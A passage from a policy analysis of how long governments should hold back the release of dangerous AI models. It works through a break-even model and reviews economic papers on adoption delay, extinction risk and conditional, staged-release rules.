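| Filter against one known jailbreak | Under 3 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Patch for a serious flaw | 2 weeks from the report | If reported by day 16 | If reported by day 76 |
| Patch and customary time to install it | 59 days from the report | No | If reported by day 31 |
| Vaccine against a new virus | 11 months for the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine | No | No |
| Patches for all flaws Glasswing has reported | Almost 4 years at the recent pace | No | No |
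| Replacement of encryption | Until 2035 on Britain's timetable | No | No |

Short delays suit urgent repairs to a few important systems, especially where the owner controls the software and can update it automatically. For vaccines and encryption, defenders gain far more from starting work years before a dangerous model exists than from delaying its release by three months.

The 30-day window in the June executive order may leave even less time for repairs, because it comes before trusted partners receive the model. Unless officials or the developer share the flaws they find, most defenders can't start patching until the window has closed. The order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws, which could let repairs begin during the review.

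## When is a delay worth its cost?

A hold of a few weeks is justified if it prevents more harm per month than it causes, provided that defenders can use the model in the meantime. The protection ends once defenders are ready or someone releases a comparable model that anyone can misuse. After that, extending the hold only adds to the harm it causes. Formal studies of AI and delay recommend waits ranging from none to many decades. Most of them examine when to adopt AI across the economy or when to launch superintelligence, so the lengths they recommend are a poor guide to a hold on one model. Their assumptions are more useful for deciding how a hold should end and whom it should exempt.

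### A break-even model

The following calculation is illustrative and uses round numbers. A developer finishes an AI model that attackers could misuse, and a government holds it for D months while defenders work with it. Without the hold, a comparable open-weight model would arrive after L months. The hold delays that model by pD months, where p is the pass-through. Defenders need N months of preparation before the risk from wide availability is acceptable.

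If the developer releases the model at once, attackers have N months of exposure to exploit. The hold shortens this period:

months of exposure avoided = the smallest of N, D and L + pD

The hold pays if:

harm per exposed month × months avoided > cost per month × D

Suppose the open-weight model is six months behind (L = 6) and defenders need nine months (N = 9). The table shows how many months of exposure each hold avoids. It also shows the break-even harm, which is the minimum harm per exposed month that would justify the hold, as a multiple of the hold's monthly cost.

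| Length of hold | Months avoided, p = 0 | Break-even harm, p = 0 | Months avoided, p = 0.5 | Break-even harm, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 9 months | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 6 | 2.0 | 9 | 1.3 |

If holding back the frontier model does not also delay the open-weight model, the hold gains nothing after month 6, when the open-weight model comes out. If each month of the hold delays the open-weight model by half a month, the gains continue until month 9, when defenders are ready. A one-month hold avoids one month of exposure in both cases, so officials could judge it without knowing how much it would delay the open-weight model, which is not known from past cases.

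By a rough estimate, the economy loses $82 million for each day a new model is delayed, or about $2.5 billion a month. If only a tenth of users would have switched to the model at once, the loss is about $250 million a month. If releasing the model would give attackers a 1% chance per month of causing a disaster, the disaster would have to cost more than $250 billion to justify the delay at the higher estimate, or more than $25 billion at the lower one.

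A hold may also have a cost that doesn't depend on its length, such as damage to investors' confidence. Suppose a hold raises the risk of an AI slump by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected loss of $540 million. If each month of the hold gains $1 billion before counting that loss, the hold must last at least 16 days to make up for it.

### Changing the inputs

If p is below 1, a hold stops adding protection after N months or L ÷ (1 − p) months, whichever comes first.

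| Case | L | N | p | Last useful month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pass-through | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Half the delay passes through | 6 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Closer follower | 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Quick repair | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Replacing encryption by 2035 | 6 | About 108 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Follower hurries because of the hold | 6 | 9 | −0.25 | 4.8 |

When a hold leads the follower to release sooner, a very long hold can protect less than a short one. If p is −0.25, a 12-month hold brings the open-weight model forward to month 3, so it avoids only three months of exposure.

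Harm is probably greatest in the early months of exposure, which a hold removes, because defenders tend to repair the most dangerous flaws first. Suppose harm would start at $4 billion a month and fall steadily to zero over nine months, while a hold costs $2.5 billion a month. Average harm would be $2 billion a month, so judged by the average, no hold would be worthwhile. But harm would exceed the cost for about the first 3.4 months, so a hold of that length would produce a net gain of $2.5 billion.

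The calculation assumes that defenders can use the model during the delay. If they can't, as was the case at first under the June order against Anthropic, much of their preparation has to wait until release, and the period of exposure starts later but is no shorter.

### Safeguards on the leader's model

The break-even model also sets the danger of the leader's release equal to that of an open-weight release. In practice, the leader's model usually has safeguards that users can't remove. Suppose those safeguards prevent 90% of the harm and the open-weight model has no safeguards, with L still at 6 and N at 9.

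If the leader's safeguards prevent 90% of the harm its model would otherwise cause, a one-month hold that doesn't delay the follower's open-weight model avoids only a tenth of a month's full harm. To justify the hold, a month's full harm would have to be ten times the monthly cost of delay. If half the delay passes through to the follower, its model arrives two weeks later and the hold avoids 0.55 months of full harm. The break-even harm then falls to 1.8 times the monthly cost. So when the leader has good safeguards, pass-through matters even for a short hold, and most of the benefit may come from slowing the follower.

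The case for delaying a model like Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, is weaker unless officials have found a serious way around them. The case is stronger for a version with fewer safeguards or for weights that a developer is about to publish.

The model leaves out several other effects. During the hold, someone may steal the AI system's weights, or the developer may use the system internally in dangerous ways. Defenders without early access can't use it for defense. The system may also be harmless, in which case the hold has only downsides.

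### Does waiting reveal the danger?

A delay can also give people time to learn how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen. If it does, some sectors can't switch back, so they keep suffering the damage.

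In their main example, the disaster has an initial probability of 20% and would take 20 years to arrive on average. It would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that had adopted the new technology couldn't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where damage would be smallest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

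If it grows 1.8 points faster, the best path takes almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short wait matters less when the eventual benefits are so large. The result reverses when damage is smaller than the sector's output, so that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

This argument does almost nothing to justify a hold of only a few weeks. At the rate of learning in the example, a quiet month lowers the probability of disaster from 20% to 19.93%, and a quiet year lowers it to 19.2%. To be worthwhile, a short hold has to produce information some other way, such as through tests.

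The result also depends heavily on whether adoption can be reversed. If only 5% of sectors were unable to switch back, the same formula would put full adoption at 15 years instead of about 43. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for an open-weight release, because the developer can't recall published weights. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, though this won't undo an attack that has already happened.

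### When people learn only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people can discover a harm only if AI is in use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

There are two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b in each, and if AI is harmful it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. If society can stop using AI after discovering the harm, full adoption in the first period is worthwhile when:

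probability of harm < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)

Here δ is the value of the second period relative to the first. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, AI is worth adopting only when the probability of harm is below 25% without learning, or below 39% with it. At a 30% probability, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.63 from then knowing whether to continue.

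The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of early adoption in Gans's model. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt sooner | Optimists slow down; pessimists may adopt sooner |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

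Gans expects laboratory tests to work less well when the harm depends on how people respond to AI. A test may show whether a model can write a working attack but is unlikely to show how millions of students will change their study habits.

Testers can learn a good deal about cyberattack risks before release, so Gans's argument is weaker there. But they don't find everything, as the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak showed. A delay is therefore most useful when testers know what they are looking for. If they don't, they could learn more from a small, closely monitored release than from another month of private testing.

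### Extinction risk and economic growth

Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. In one version of his model, AI raises annual consumption growth from 2% to 10%, but adopting it carries a one-time risk that everyone dies.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. At 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of wellbeing. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

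| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Longer lives also offset extinction risk directly, since both affect a person's chance of being alive.

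Jones's model leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden's 2024 extension adds pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing for some time is best under certain assumptions.

Jones's equations can also give a rough test for a short delay. With a risk aversion of 2, postponing the 10% growth by one month is as bad as raising the risk of extinction by 0.016 percentage points, or about one in 6,000. If AI would also halve the death rate, the figure is about one in 1,800. A month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the relevant figure.

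These thresholds are low, and they probably overstate the cost of a delay, because delaying one finished AI model wouldn't postpone the whole growth boom by a month. But nobody can yet measure whether a month of safety work reduces the risk of extinction by one in 6,000. The break-even model is more useful for an AI model whose main danger is cybercrime.

### Optimal timing for people now alive

Delay looks much more harmful in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper considers only people now alive and assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would end ageing. Remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would extend the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

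If safety work keeps reducing the risk, it may be better to wait. But people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's assumptions imply that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is 0.105 and the target is 18.6%. The best wait is then eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If it starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

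When the risk is 20%, waiting another month is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.16 percentage points. This threshold is ten times the lower threshold from Jones's model, mainly because Bostrom assumes that success would save so many of the people who would otherwise die.

In a later part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that safety research would progress fastest just after the system exists, because researchers could then study it directly. In his example, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly. One month of work in the first phase would cut a 20% risk to about 18%. A system with an initial risk of 5% would justify a wait of 3.6 months, and one with an initial risk of 20% would justify a wait of 1.3 years.

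These rates are assumptions, but the reasoning supports delaying the release of a finished model rather than pausing earlier. The argument is strongest if the developer uses the delay to study the model, and weaker if staff spend it building the successor.

Bostrom's estimate of the harm from delay applies only if the delay postpones superintelligence. A 19-day hold on Fable 5 probably didn't postpone it by 19 days, since the company could keep working internally. Bostrom's model also leaves out future generations. He acknowledges that if their existence counts, even very long delays can be right when they reduce the risk of extinction.

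He also warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work into the military or less careful countries, add paperwork without improving safety, or become permanent. He considers it less risky for the leading developer to pause until a competitor catches up, because such a pause ends naturally. But today's leads are a few months, so it couldn't last long.

### Should a hold end on a date or on a result?

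In several of these models, the best rules change with the evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing a company that may know more about a technology and has less to lose from its harms. People learn about the technology both by waiting and by using it, and its spread can't be reversed. When the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants, no rule gives a better worst-case result than capping how far the technology may spread at each date and changing the cap as evidence arrives.

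This cap is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related result for research and development, with limits that change with the regulator's beliefs. Neither result gives a length in days, and both assume that the regulator interprets the evidence correctly.

A conditional rule can cost much less than a fixed delay. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault that takes 90 days to repair, and a two-week test finds every such fault. A fixed 90-day hold delays every model by 90 days. Releasing the good models after two weeks and holding only the faulty ones for 90 days cuts the average delay to 29 days and protects people just as well. At $82 million a day, the average cost falls from $7.4 billion to $2.4 billion. But if the test misses half the faults, one model in ten is released with a serious fault.

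Safety tests can shorten or lengthen the wait before launch. Bostrom adds imperfect tests to eight scenarios. In one, the average launch comes about two years sooner. In another, it comes almost two years later, and the average risk falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In both cases the launch decision improves because it depends on what the tests find.

A conditional hold may have no predictable end, which can discourage investment more than a known delay of the same average length. Lawmakers may be unable to guarantee both a maximum risk and a maximum delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which full-speed development takes 18 months and the rule may add at most 12. To stay under the risk limit, safety research has to make the final model 57 times safer, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all computing power devoted to safety. If the research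 is less than 57% as productive as assumed, it would take more than the 30 months available, and no rule could meet both limits.

In Gan's scenario, developing extremely capable AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the numbers don't apply to delaying a single model. But a regulator still has to decide what happens if the problem remains at the deadline.

One reasonable design is a short initial hold, perhaps 30 days, after which the developer may release the model unless officials have found a specific fault. Officials could extend the hold only while someone is repairing that fault, and would have to justify each extension. The hold would also end if an equally dangerous open-weight model appeared, because keeping the leader's safer version off the market would then achieve little.

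### One company or every company?

An order delaying one company's release protects the public only until a close rival catches up. Applying the same rule to all leading developers is fairer and protects people for longer, but it hurts customers more because none of them can buy the newest generation of models.

Foreign developers limit what a domestic rule can achieve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that learns partly from the leader. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. In the break-even model, this corresponds to a pass-through of one half. But Gan took the 12-month figure from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't independent evidence of pass-through. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch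 up in 4.4 months.

In the same scenario, a monthly limit on the leader's risk makes the leader safer but raises the risk to the world, because the follower can catch up when both are very capable. This is an argument against slowing one country's development for long, but it applies much less to delaying the release of a finished product.

Companies could also agree on delays themselves. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Samuel Hammond argues that slow human work used to create gaps between models, which gave researchers and society time to adapt. He expects these gaps to disappear as AI automates research, and proposes an industry agreement that includes coordinated delays and has limited exemptions from competition law. If new models did arrive every few days, a separate 30-day hold for each would make little sense, and officials would have to review larger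 steps in capability.

### Who should have early access?

Almost any hold should include staged release, since defenders can do much less without the model. Staged release also preserves some of the model's benefits during the delay, because some of the most valuable users don't have to wait. It lets developers learn from real use, as Gans recommends, while limiting the damage users can do.

Which users get access matters more than how many do. Maintainers of widely used software can protect millions of people, while a large customer with no security role may gain a commercial advantage without protecting anyone else. Each additional user also makes a leak or misuse more likely.

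Officials can also limit a hold to the dangerous uses. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly recommend that, when a regulator can't tax each sector according to its risk, low-risk sectors be free to use the technology while the riskiest ones wait. A developer could release a model for writing and ordinary programming but restrict its hacking abilities to approved users. This works only if the safeguards reliably separate hacking from ordinary uses, which Fable 5's new filter didn't always do.

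### What should officials publish?

Developers need to know which findings would extend a hold, who decides, and what fixes would end it. Publishing these criteria reduces uncertainty for investors and can also shorten reviews, as it did for medical devices.

Even if the test questions stay secret, officials could publish which abilities they test and what level of performance causes concern. Outsiders could then check whether similar results led to similar decisions.

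Criteria are useful only if officials act on them, even under political pressure. Officials must be able to stop a release after a bad result and end a hold after a good one.
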